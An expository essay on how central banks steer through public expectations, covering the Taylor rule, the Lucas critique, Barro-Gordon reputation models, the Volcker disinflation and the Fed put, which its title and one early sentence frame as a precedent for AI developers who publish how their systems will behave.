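# Central bank communication as a precedent for an AI whose policy is public

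## How a central bank steers by what people expect

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the terms on which commercial banks can borrow it. Examples are the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States and the European Central Bank in the euro area. Most central banks aim to keep inflation low and steady, commonly at about 2% a year, and some, including the Fed, also have a legal duty to support employment. Their main tool is the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that they control. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Fed sets a target range for it. On 16 September 2026, the Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, raised that range to between 3.75% and 4% (Federal Reserve, *FOMC Statement*, 2026).

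A central bank's policy rate applies to overnight loans, which almost nobody outside the banks takes out. It matters to everyone else because households, firms and investors watch the central bank, know roughly how it behaves, and act today on what they expect it to do next. The bank's staff use models of those same people when they advise on the rate. Central bankers have therefore spent some fifty years studying what happens when a large actor chooses its policy using a model of people who know that policy and adapt to it. Developers of AI systems have begun to face the same question, since several of them publish documents that state how their systems will behave, and users adjust to what they read and see.

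### Short rates, long rates and the zero lower bound

A family may take out a mortgage for decades, and a firm may borrow for years to build a factory, so their spending depends mostly on long-term interest rates. Investors set these rates by trading with one another. An investor with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year bond or make a short loan and keep renewing it. If one option looks clearly better, investors move their money until it no longer does. Economists at the San Francisco Fed therefore split a ten-year rate into the average short rate that investors expect over the ten years and a term premium, which is the extra yield beyond that average.

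Suppose that the policy rate is 0% this year, that investors expect it to be 3% next year, and that the term premium is zero. Investors expect a one-year loan of $100, renewed for a second year, to return $103, so a two-year bond has to yield about 1.5% a year to match it. If people come to expect 0% next year as well, the renewed loan returns only $100, and the two-year yield falls to about 0%. A firm that borrows $1 million for two years then saves about $30,000 in interest, although the central bank has not changed its policy rate.

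A central bank that persuades everyone about the future path of its own rate still does not fully determine long rates, because a long yield depends on both expected short rates and a term premium. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, gives an example in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 4*. On 2 January 2014 a ten-year US government bond paid 3.2%, and by the estimate he used, the term premium made up 1.6 percentage points of that. Economists cannot observe the term premium directly, so they estimate it from short and long rates. It changes with investors' fear of inflation and their demand for safe bonds. In 2006 the Fed raised short rates and long rates did not follow, which Bernanke attributes to an unusually low term premium.

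A central bank relies more on expectations when it cannot usefully cut the policy rate any further. The level at which this happens, near zero, is called the zero lower bound. It exists because banknotes pay 0%, so savers who faced a steeply negative rate on their deposits could hold cash instead. The limit is not exact, so economists write of zero "or some bound close to zero", as in the blog post *Bernanke and low real interest rates* (2015), and several European central banks have set rates slightly below zero. The Fed cut its rate nearly to zero in December 2008. It then bought long-term bonds to push down the term premium, and the Brookings post cites an estimate that ten-year premiums fell by about 1.1 percentage points in total on the days when the Fed announced such purchases. The Fed could also still influence what people expected short rates to be in later years, as in the two-year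 example.

### The reaction function

People who forecast the policy rate need some idea of how the bank responds to news. Economists call this the reaction function: the rule, written or implied, that links what a central bank sees in the economy to the interest rate it sets. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, wrote down the best-known version, for the federal funds rate *r*:

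*r* = *p* + 0.5*y* + 0.5(*p* − 2) + 2

Here *p* is inflation over the previous four quarters and *y* is the percentage by which inflation-adjusted output exceeds its trend. When inflation is 2% and output is on trend, the rate is 4%. Because *p* appears twice, an extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

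A central bank can set its interest rate far from the one the formula gives. The National's *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening* (2026) gives October 2026 inflation, on the Fed's preferred measure, as 3.8%. If output was on trend, the Taylor rate was 3.8 + 0 + 0.9 + 2, or 6.7%. Without food and energy prices, inflation was 3.3%, and the formula gives about 6%. The Fed's range was at least two points below both results. This is partly because Fed officials usually disregard price rises caused by energy or tariffs, which they expect to pass.

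Taylor did not intend anyone to apply the equation mechanically. He noted that it tracked the Fed's actual rate closely from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the Fed eased after the stock market crash, and he thought such exceptions reasonable. He used "policy rule" more loosely to mean a contingency plan that policymakers follow for several years and apply with judgment. Whether the Fed has followed even such a plan closely is debatable, and Wickens, in *The Taylor Rule*, found that it never followed the original formula. In practice, the public has to infer a central bank's reaction function from what the bank does and how its officials explain it.

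The results of that inference show up in prices. A federal funds futures contract is a bet on the average federal funds rate in a given month, and its price is 100 minus that rate. Suppose the rate is 3.88% and the contract for the month after a meeting trades at 95.92, which implies 4.08%. If the only possible outcomes are no change and a rise of 25 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point), traders are putting the chance of a rise at 20 out of 25, or 80%. FedWatch, a tool of the exchange operator CME, turns futures prices into such odds. EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026) reported on 18 November that the odds of a half-point rise were 4.6%. By 3 December, according to NDTV Profit's *10-Year Yield Above 5%, Rate Hike Odds At 100%*, they had climbed to 8.5%. The two-year government bond yield was then 4.85%, almost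 a full point above the middle of the Fed's range. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, had offered no path for future rates after the October meeting. Traders had inferred one from the inflation data and the speeches of his colleagues, one of whom had since said he was open to a half-point rise.

Futures prices change by the minute, but they include some payment for risk as well as a forecast. Surveys avoid this by asking professional forecasters where they expect the short rate to be on various dates, though they come out less often and cover fewer people. An economist can subtract the average forecast from a long yield and treat the rest as the term premium.

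### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, governments and central banks were choosing policies with large econometric models, systems of equations whose coefficients economists had estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they ran both through the same equations. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this comparison was useless, however well the models forecast the next few quarters.

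He wrote the models in a general form:

*y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*, *ε*(*t*))

The state of the economy next period depends on its current state, *y*; on policy and other outside forces, *x*; on random shocks, *ε*; and on coefficients, *θ*, that summarise how people behave. The standard method was to estimate *θ* once and then try out different values of *x*. But *θ* comes from the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect *x* to be in future. Holding *θ* fixed while changing the policy therefore assumes that people's expectations about policy don't change with it. Lucas proposed writing the coefficients as *θ*(*λ*), where *λ* is the policy rule, and estimating how behaviour varies with the rule.

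One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. If a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's capital costs 14% a year, then holding the machine for a year costs $114 minus the $85 it is then worth, or $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of this machine, but it also lowers the price of next year's machines and so the resale value of the old one, and the yearly cost falls only to $26.10. If the credit lasts a single year, the firm pays $90 and still owns a machine worth $85 at the end, so the cost falls to $17.60. The temporary credit cuts the cost by about four times as much. Lucas's own calculation also counts the purchases that firms put off in years without a credit because they expect one to come. For a credit that is typically on for one year and off for five, he found an effect about 4.5 times the estimate that economists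 got by treating every credit as permanent, and about 7 times in the extreme case. He expected a more realistic model of delays to shrink the ratio somewhat. The effect of a credit thus depends heavily on how long firms think it will last, so a coefficient estimated from past credits is not enough to predict the effect of a new one.

Central banks had more reason to worry about Lucas's treatment of the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, each seller sees the price of its own goods but not the general price level, so it mistakes part of a general rise in prices for stronger demand and produces more. Output rises above trend only as far as inflation exceeds what sellers expected. As long as average inflation is steady, an economist who plots the data will see what looks like a reliable trade-off. But if the government tries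 to use it by running higher inflation year after year, sellers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

Lucas concluded from this that if a bank changes its policy through a string of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn of the change slowly and partly mistake it for noise, and no economist can say how they will respond. Economists have some hope of forecasting the response if the bank instead changes a rule that is openly discussed. Policymakers who want to predict how citizens will react, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence".

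### Putting the policy inside the model

Economists answered the critique by making expectations a result of the model. Rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in the early 1960s, is the assumption that people's forecasts agree with the model that describes them, including its policy. Sargent explains in *Rational Expectations* that people make mistakes, but not persistently in one direction, because anyone who noticed such a pattern would profit by correcting it.

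The assumption makes outcomes and expectations depend on each other. Economists deal with this by solving for a fixed point, which *Rational Expectations* (2018), an entry in a standard reference work, defines as expectations that generate the outcomes which confirm them. As an invented example, suppose that under the present policy inflation is 1% plus half of whatever rate people expect. If they expect 4%, inflation is 3%, and they have reason to revise their forecast. If they expect 2%, inflation is 2%, as they expected. Now suppose the bank tightens, and inflation becomes 0.5% plus half of what people expect. An economist who assumes people still expect 2% will forecast 1.5%. People who understand the new policy will see that 1% is the only forecast that comes true, and inflation will be 1%.

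A bank can look for the best rule by comparing the fixed points that different rules lead to. Strictly, though, a fixed point is a policy and a set of responses that are each right given the other, so the bank must still want to follow its rule after people have acted on it. If it doesn't, economists call the policy time-inconsistent.

*Practical Policy Evaluation* (Kocherlakota 2018) argues that a central bank does not need this apparatus for an ordinary meeting. Policymakers rarely choose a whole regime. Usually they decide whether to move the rate by a quarter point, as they have done many times before. If the public already regards any such move as normal for this bank, the move changes nobody's view of its strategy. The bank can then estimate the effect by a regression on past data, provided that some past moves happened for reasons unconnected with the economy and so serve as natural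 experiments. The disagreement with Lucas is narrower than it looks, because he and Kocherlakota would both accept that the old estimates fail when a decision leads people to revise their idea of how the bank behaves. The bank therefore has to judge, case by case, whether a decision will do that.

An older objection is that the strategy of Lucas and Sargent is open to Lucas's own criticism, which Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed, according to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. An economist who compares two rules treats a change of rule as possible, but the people in the model usually behave as though the current rule will last forever.

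Central banks today use several kinds of model. They still use large econometric models, and economists have found ways to make the expectations in them respond to the policy under study. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes an early method and applies it to two models from the Federal Reserve system. By 1993, seven of the nine multicountry models in a comparison that Taylor summarised had rational expectations. The standard model is now New Keynesian. In it, households base their spending on expected income and interest rates. Firms change prices only occasionally, so they set them based on expected costs. A reaction function, often a variant of the Taylor rule, describes how the central bank sets interest rates. For the next quarter or two, staff also rely on statistical forecasts with little theory in them. Because the models disagree, Cochrane,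 Taylor and Wieland recommend a simple rule that does tolerably well in all of them over one that is ideal in a single model.

The fixed point depends on people knowing the policy and reasoning correctly about what follows from it. Lucas said explicitly that he did not assume people would work out the policy instantly. Sargent defends the assumption of correct reasoning by arguing that people who forecast the same thing repeatedly learn to remove avoidable errors. That defence is fair for the price of wheat but weaker for a bank's first year at the zero lower bound. The economist David Glasner objects in *Making Sense of Rational Expectations* (2016) that the fixed point is out of reach unless everybody holds the same expectations. If two people expect different prices, he argues, at least one of them must revise his plans, and the revision changes the price. This is too strict as a general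 claim, because the sellers in Lucas's Phillips curve hold different estimates of the price level, each the best available given what that seller can see. But the objection does apply to any calculation in which the whole public works out the same path for interest rates.

Finally, people have to believe that the bank will do what it says. A bank can tell people its rule by publishing it, and can make the rule easier to reason about by explaining it. Getting people to believe the bank will follow the rule is harder, because it may still have a motive to depart from it later.

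## Promises that are not believed, and the price of being believed: 1977 to 1987

Even a bank that shares the public's aims can have a motive to break its promises. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by making the best decision at each date than by following a rule, even when everybody agrees on its objective and it knows the size and timing of the effects of its actions. The result was surprising because the problem could arise in a society of identical households, whereas complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand, as Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

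### The best plan today and the best plan later

Suppose a river plain floods so often that it is best left empty, but if people build there, it is worth protecting them with dams and levees. The government announces that it won't build any. If people believe the announcement, they stay away and the government spends nothing. But people can work out that once there are houses on the plain, the government will prefer building levees to letting them flood. So unless a law forbids building houses there, people build them, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

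Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, so a government that considered only the current situation would cancel the patent. Few people would propose this, because inventors would anticipate it. Economists instead ask how long patents should last as a standing rule. Kydland and Prescott complained that the same economists, when advising on inflation, still recommended whatever was best given the current situation.

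Their general argument needs only two periods. In the first, people act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that plans both periods at the start considers how its later policy will affect those early decisions. A government that chooses afresh in the second period has no reason to, because people have already acted. The two choices are the same only if people's early decisions don't depend on later policy or don't matter to the government's objective.

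Kydland and Prescott had first tried to show that optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer moving systems, could be applied to an economy with rational expectations. They noticed that the resulting policy was not the best one, but thought this a minor problem until the economist Christopher Sims criticised their first analyses. A rocket's path depends on where it is now and what its controls have done so far, whereas a household's spending also depends on what it expects policymakers to do next year. A government that chooses afresh each time considers every future consequence of its decision, but it still goes wrong because nothing makes its successors consider how their policies, once people foresee them, affect what people do now. The economy can therefore settle at a fixed point where everybody is worse off than under a rule.

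### Why a promise of zero inflation fails

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the case of inflation to one line. In each period the central bank tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

*z* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed contracts and set prices, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation. The second term is the gain from unexpected inflation. Surprise inflation temporarily lowers unemployment below its natural rate, the rate that prevails when inflation matches expectations. Policymakers may want this if taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. American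 public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, so one unexpected percentage point of inflation reduced its real value by about $10 billion.

People form πᵉ before the bank chooses π, so the bank treats πᵉ as given. Raising inflation adds to the harm at a rate of *a*π and to the gain at a rate of *b*, so the bank raises it until *a*π = *b*, which gives π = *b*/*a*. For example, suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, with inflation in percent. The bank chooses 5%. People who understand the bank's position expect 5%, so nobody is surprised and unemployment stays at its natural rate. The loss is (1/2) × 25, or 12.5. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 0.

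The bank can, of course, promise zero. The table gives its loss for each combination of what people expect and what it does.

| People expect | The bank delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | −12.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 0% | 25 |

The bank gains 12.5 by breaking its promise, whether or not people believe it. If they don't believe it, keeping the promise would bring inflation five points below what they had planned for and so cause a recession. The bank therefore breaks the promise in either case, and people who know this never believe it. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) defined discretion as policy that gives no guarantees about the government's future behaviour.

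The difficulty depends on *b* being positive. Alan Blinder, an economist who served as the Fed's vice-chair in the 1990s, objected in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had not met this temptation there, and that a central bank can decline to push unemployment below its natural rate. If *b* is zero, discretion gives zero inflation and the bank has no trouble being believed. The objection is a good one for calm years, but Barro and Gordon let *b* vary. They expected it to be high during recessions and wars, and also when taxes are very burdensome or public debt is large. A bank that does not want a boom may still abandon its inflation promise in a slump, as the Fed did in 1980.

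### What a loss of trust can enforce

A central bank makes its decision repeatedly, and people remember what it did before. Barro and Gordon assumed that people trust the announced rule as long as last period's inflation was what they had expected. If the bank breaks the rule, people expect the discretionary rate, *b*/*a*, for one period, and then trust the bank again. Let δ be the weight that the bank puts on next period's loss compared with this period's.

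In the example, breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 12.5 now. Next period it suffers a loss of 12.5 that it would otherwise have avoided, which it counts as 11.25 when δ = 0.9. Because δ is always below 1, the punishment is always smaller than the gain, so one period of lost trust can never make the bank keep that promise.

It can hold the bank to a less ambitious promise. For an announced rate π\*, the gain from cheating is (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π\*)², which shrinks as the promise gets closer to what the bank would do anyway. The punishment is δ(*a*/2)[(*b*/*a*)² − π\*²]. The lowest rate that the bank will respect is the one at which the two are equal. Dividing both sides by (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π\*) leaves

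*b*/*a* − π\* = δ(*b*/*a* + π\*), so π\* = (*b*/*a*)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

With *b*/*a* = 5% and δ = 0.9, the best rule the bank can keep is 5 × 0.1/1.9, or about 0.26%. The threat of one bad period gives the bank nearly all the benefit of a binding rule. With δ = 0.5, for example under a government that expects to lose the next election, the best rule is about 1.7%.

Barro and Gordon also allowed *b* to change after people have formed their expectations. If it is 3 in an ordinary year and 7 in an emergency, with equal odds, the ideal rule is inflation of −2% in ordinary years and 2% in emergencies. People rightly expect zero on average, so the bank can surprise them with higher inflation in an emergency, when a surprise is most valuable. But in every ordinary year it has to deliver less inflation than people expected, which loses some jobs, even though zero would look better at the time. Barro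 and Gordon describe this as an investment in credibility, which the bank makes in ordinary years, when *b* is low, and draws on in an emergency. They also show that the threat of one bad period cannot fully enforce this ideal rule either.

The result depends heavily on how long people withhold trust. If they did so for two periods, the bank would count the punishment as 11.25 + 10.125, which exceeds 12.5, and it could keep a promise of zero inflation. Even with one period, any rate from 0.26% to 5% can last once people expect it. Barro and Gordon assume that the bank announces the best of these rates and that people judge it by that announcement. The announcement therefore has some effect, because it settles which of the possible rates people expect. But Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to say how long the punishment would last.

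Barro (1986), in *Reputation and monetary policy*, named this as one of two shortcomings. The other was that the threat works only if the game has no last period. If everyone knows when the bank's leaders will leave, the leaders will cheat in their final year. Nobody will trust them that year whatever they do the year before, so they will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present.

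### Working out what kind of bank it is

Economists avoided both shortcomings by modeling a public that is unsure what kind of bank it faces. Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* used a method that David Kreps and Robert Wilson had developed for other games of reputation, and Barro built a similar model. In the simplest version, the bank is either tough, and always delivers zero inflation, or weak, and has the preferences in the formula above. People can't see which. A weak bank may deliver zero inflation for a time so that people think it might be tough. This keeps their expectations low and makes a later surprise more valuable.

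People revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence. Suppose they think there is a 0.2 chance that the bank is tough, and that a weak bank would imitate a tough one half the time. The chance of low inflation is then 0.2 from a tough bank plus 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from a weak one, or 0.6 in total. After one spell of low inflation, the belief that the bank is tough rises to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. A second spell raises it to 1/2 and a third to 2/3. A burst of inflation at any point cuts it to 0, because a tough bank would never have produced one. The bank's announcements don't affect these beliefs, because a weak bank would make the same announcements as a tough one.

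The arithmetic also shows how a tough bank can cause a recession. If a weak bank that gives in produces 5% inflation, people who see a 0.2 probability that the bank is tough expect inflation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 5%, or 2%. The tough bank delivers 0%, two points less than firms and workers expected. The next time they expect about 1.7%, and after that 1.25%. Unemployment stays above its natural rate, by less each time, until they are convinced. Backus and Driffill gave this as a reason why attempts to reduce inflation may lead to recession. In *Credibility and Commitment in Economic Policy* (1985), they calculated that disinflation may do considerably more economic harm when a government cannot commit itself than when it can commit to its preferred plan.

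In the full model, the chance of imitation varies instead of staying at one half. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*, found an outcome in which the government and the public both act partly at random and learn about each other until the uncertainty ends. Early on, a weak bank has much to gain from its reputation and imitates a tough one, so people learn very little from its low inflation. Near the end of its term it begins to give in. Driffill states the central result in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*: uncertainty about a government's aims may give it a reason to keep inflation at zero for most of the game, without any formal commitment. But this also means that several years of good behaviour are weak evidence about what the bank will do in its last year.

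If the public's belief that a government is tough on inflation falls to exactly zero, it can never recover, but real central banks do regain trust. Christopher Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006) allowed the type of government to change over time without people seeing it. If there is one chance in twenty that a tough leadership has replaced a weak one, the belief restarts at 0.05 after a burst of inflation, and one spell of low inflation raises it only to about 0.1, so trust that was lost at once returns slowly. More recent models also give the announcement a larger role. In these models, a bank that is free to do as it likes announces a target, and people think it might be a bank that always does what it has announced. This gives the free bank a reason to stay close to its target. The strength of that reason depends on the target, so the bank has to consider its own later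 temptation to abandon the target when choosing what to announce.

Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer (1986) modeled a central bank whose concern for employment drifts over time, in ways only the bank can observe, and whose control of the money supply is imprecise. The public has to judge from a noisy record whether a rise in money growth is an accident or a change in the bank's aims. Cukierman and Meltzer found that such a bank may deliberately choose less precise control than it could achieve, because people then take longer to notice a change in its aims and the bank can surprise them when it most wants to. The drawback is that people also take longer to believe the bank when it turns against inflation.

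Kenneth Rogoff (1985) proposed that a government hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the running example, a banker with *a* = 2 produces 2.5% inflation instead of 5%, without promising anything, because that is what this person will want to do when the time comes. But the banker also responds less to shocks. When *b* is 3 in ordinary years and 7 in emergencies, the conservative banker lets inflation vary between 1.5% and 3.5%, while a banker with the public's preferences would let it vary between 3% and 7%. Rogoff concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than the public does, but not about inflation alone.

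### Paul Volcker's two attempts

The United States had its own record of promises by then. The Fed raised interest rates to fight inflation in 1968 and 1969 and again in 1973 and 1974. Each time, a recession followed and inflation dipped, then rose higher than before. From 1975 the Fed announced yearly ranges for money supply growth, but from 1976 to 1978 growth exceeded the top of the range. In October 1978 Congress passed a law that set goals of 3% inflation by 1983 and zero by 1988, provided that this did not hinder efforts to lower unemployment, but the law authorised no programmes to reach them. *The incredible Volcker disinflation* (Goodfriend and King, 2005) reconstructs what happened next from the transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting committee.

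Paul Volcker became Fed chairman in August 1979, with inflation at 9%. While running the New York Fed, he had voted against the committee's decisions so often that his predecessor as chairman called him "a constant no". In September the Fed's board raised one of its lending rates by a vote of four to three. Newspapers reported the split, and commodity prices jumped, apparently because speculators concluded that a divided Fed would not go much further.

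On 6 October 1979 Volcker announced that the Fed would target bank reserves to control money growth, and would let the policy rate move much more than before. The committee adopted the change largely to gain credibility. The public could check whether the Fed met a money target, and committee members then felt bound to meet it even when doing so caused swings in interest rates that they thought harmful. Some historians think the procedure also allowed the Fed to blame the market for high rates. Volcker spent the following weeks travelling around the country, and told the committee in November that the first question he got was "are you going to stick with it?"

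At the end of 1979 the policy rate was about 13.5% and the yield on ten-year government bonds was 10.5%. By early February 1980 the ten-year yield had risen to nearly 12%, although the policy rate had slipped below 13%. Goodfriend calls such a jump an inflation scare, meaning that investors suddenly expect more inflation over many years. The Fed responded by raising the policy rate to about 19% by early April. Meanwhile, President Carter imposed controls on consumer credit, and households cut their borrowing sharply. Output fell at an annual rate of nearly 9% in the second quarter. Governor Charles Partee had already told his colleagues that he would hate to have to say he had been "defending our credibility" during the crash. In April the Fed began to cut, and by July the policy rate was 9%.

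Inflation was still over 10% that autumn, and the policy rate was about where it had been a year earlier. A household or bond trader who had watched the Fed since 1968 had just seen it reverse course again. In terms of the reputation models, people had thought there was a small chance that the Fed was tough, and had then seen it do what a weak one would do. Some committee members thought at the time that the reversal would damage the Fed's credibility. Goodfriend and King agree, and think it probably made the later recession worse.

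The second attempt began in late 1980. The policy rate rose from 9% in July to nearly 19% in December, and *Imperfect Credibility and Inflation Persistence* (Erceg and Levin, 2000) puts it at 20% by early 1981. Apart from a dip in the spring, it stayed near 19% until the summer. Despite the tighter policy, the ten-year yield climbed from about 12% to more than 15% in October 1981, a larger scare than the one in 1980. Goodfriend and King think this convinced the committee to accept a recession, since the alternative was to go through the same episode every few years. A recession had begun in July. In December, Volcker told the committee that because people were so sceptical, long-term rates would not come down fast enough to allow a recovery.

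Inflation fell from over 10% in early 1981 to under 6% by the middle of 1982 and to about 4% by the end of 1983. Unemployment, which was 6% when Volcker announced the new procedure, reached 10.8% at the end of 1982. In October 1982, with inflation around 5%, Volcker announced that the Fed would put less emphasis on money targets. It had already cut the policy rate from over 14% in July to around 9%. The recession ended in November.

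### How much of the recession was the price of disbelief

Economists had expected a larger loss of output. In 1978 Arthur Okun surveyed six statistical models and reported that lowering inflation by one point would reduce output by an average of 10% of a year's total, with a range of 6% to 18%. On that estimate, the six-point fall under Volcker should have meant a loss of between 36% and 108% of a year's output. Goodfriend and King, measuring output against its trend, put the actual loss at about 20%, or a little over 3% for each point of inflation. Erceg and Levin used a different estimate of what the economy could have produced and got 1.7% per point. Both figures are far below Okun's average, but they differ enough that a model's exact match to either one is weak evidence for the model.

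Sargent had argued that the loss need not be large. In *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) he studied Austria, Hungary, Germany and Poland after the First World War, where prices had been multiplying within a year. In each country inflation stopped abruptly, and the loss of output was much smaller than estimates like Okun's implied. The governments had changed the whole basis of policy at once, by bringing their budgets under control and setting up central banks that could not legally print money to cover deficits. People could see the change and that it would be hard to reverse. On this view inflation has momentum only as long as people expect the policy behind it to continue. Sargent's cases are extreme, however, because hardly anyone signs a three-year wage contract in the national currency during a hyperinflation, and many American firms and unions had signed such contracts.

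Laurence Ball's *Credible Disinflation with Staggered Price-Setting* (1994) sharpened the puzzle by allowing for prices that firms fix in advance and still finding no recession. The reason lies in the New Keynesian equation for prices, in which inflation today equals the inflation that firms expect next quarter plus a multiple, *h*, of the amount by which output exceeds capacity. If firms expect inflation to be lower next quarter, output must be above capacity today, so a gradual disinflation that everyone believes produces a small boom. Since the early 1980s brought the deepest American recession since the war, either people did not believe the Fed or the equation is wrong.

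Goodfriend and King take the side of disbelief. They suppose that inflation comes down from 10% to 4% in ten equal quarterly steps of *m* = 0.6 points, and that people give a probability γ to the plan surviving into the next quarter. If it fails, inflation goes back to 10% for good. After *t* quarters, output relative to capacity is

[γ*m* − (1 − γ)*mt*]/*h*

The first part is Ball's boom, and the second is the recession caused by doubt. The second part grows with *t*, because the further inflation has fallen, the larger the jump in inflation that firms have to guard against when they set prices. Output stays at capacity only if γ is at least *t*/(*t* + 1). After four quarters people would have to be 80% sure that the plan will survive another quarter, and after nine quarters 90% sure. Doubts that would be harmless at the start of a disinflation are enough to cause a recession near its end.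 When Goodfriend and King assume that people give the plan no chance in the first year and then gradually come to believe in it over the next three, output reaches its lowest point after two years and recovers slowly, much as it did in the actual disinflation.

Their main evidence for these beliefs is the bond market. Between early 1981 and mid-1982 inflation almost halved, while the ten-year yield rose from around 13% to over 14%. A higher term premium could also have pushed the yield up, for example because short rates were very volatile. Surveys of forecasters don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. According to Erceg and Levin, forecasts of inflation a year ahead were too high by more than 1.5 percentage points on average from 1981 to 1985, and forecasts for the next ten years fell even more slowly.

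Goodfriend and King's calculation is weak because they chose the path of beliefs themselves and let doubt account for the entire recession. Erceg and Levin derived the beliefs. In their model, people can't see the Fed's inflation target. They infer it from interest rates, which respond to both lasting changes in the target and temporary disturbances, and they separate the two as well as that information allows. From published forecasts, Erceg and Levin estimated that people closed about 13% of the remaining gap each quarter. If the Fed lowered its target from 10% to 4% in one go, people would believe the target was about 9.2% after one quarter, 7.4% after a year and 6% after two. The model then predicts a loss of 1.6% of a year's output for each point that inflation falls, close to their estimate of 1.7% for the actual disinflation. If people in the model learn the target at once, inflation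 reaches 4% within a year, and output drops briefly and then rises above its starting level.

The model fits less well in other respects. Its output hits bottom two or three quarters after the shock, but actual output took more than a year and a half. Actual forecast errors were also larger than those in the model and hardly shrank with time. In early 1984 forecasters still expected inflation of about 5%, nearly two points above the actual rate. The loss per point ranges from 0.7% to 2.2%, depending on how costly it is for firms to change their stock of machines and buildings, which economists can estimate only roughly.

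Critics of the credibility account say that inflation is slow to change. Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore built a model in which workers compare their real wages with those in other recent contracts, so that past inflation feeds into present inflation whatever people think of the central bank. Other models assume that some people base their forecasts on past inflation. In such models, disinflation causes a substantial loss of output even when everyone trusts the central bank, and several studies have found that greater credibility reduces this loss only a little. Adam Posen compared countries in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) and found that the loss was no smaller where the central bank was more independent, although independence should make promises easier to believe.

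Erceg and Levin have two answers. First, American inflation was very persistent from about 1965 to 1984 but much less so before and after, which is hard to explain if the persistence comes from the way people write contracts. Second, forecasters did more than extrapolate, since they began to lower their forecasts in late 1980, when the Fed tightened for the second time, some months before inflation began to fall. People's beliefs about the Fed therefore probably increased the output lost in the disinflation. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a mixture of slow learning and backward-looking habits would produce much the same record, and because Erceg and Levin found similar losses in Britain and Canada, at 1.4% and 1.3% of a year's output for each point of inflation removed.

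Credibility returned years after inflation had fallen. In the first half of 1983, inflation was down to around 4%, but the ten-year yield did not fall below 10%, and the Fed kept the policy rate at 8% to 9%. Investors began to fear inflation again in 1983 and 1984, and the Fed again kept policy tight. The yield did not fall to 7.5% until 1986, more than six years after the announcement of October 1979. Long rates jumped again in 1987, the year Alan Greenspan succeeded Volcker as chairman.

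## Counting on a rescue: the Fed put from 1987

Alan Greenspan had been the Fed's chairman for ten weeks when American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. The next morning the Fed announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with cash, and over the following weeks it lowered interest rates. Volcker had spent years convincing people that the Fed would be tough on inflation. Under Greenspan, investors also began to believe that the Fed's reaction function included helping them when shares fell steeply.

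A put option is a contract that gives its owner the right to sell an asset at an agreed price, however low the market price falls. An investor who owns a share worth $100 and a put with an agreed price of $90 can lose at most $10 plus the price of the put. People who speak of a "Fed put" claim that shareholders hold something like this contract for free, because the Fed cuts interest rates when share prices drop.

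### From the 1987 crash to March 2020

*The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) traces the name to a *Financial Times* article of February 2000, which credited analysts at Merrill Lynch with the phrase "the Greenspan put". The article listed four occasions on which Greenspan had come to the rescue: the 1987 crash, the American banking crisis of 1990, Mexico's devaluation in 1994, and the near-collapse in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily. In 1998 the New York Fed brought the fund's creditors together to put in new money, and the Fed cut its policy rate three times in seven weeks. O'Reilly's *Moral Hazard* quotes Greenspan conceding that the Fed's involvement may have created "some moral hazard, however slight". Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss.

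In 2001, after the boom in internet shares had ended, the Fed cut its interest rate eleven times, from 6.5% to 1.75%. It made one of these cuts about an hour before the stock market reopened after the attacks of 11 September, but shares fell heavily that day anyway. Between the Fed's September and October meetings in 2008, shares returned almost 30 percentage points less than Treasury bills. By December the Fed had cut its rate nearly to zero, but over 2007 and 2008 shares still lost about 40% of their value, a loss that a real put would have limited.

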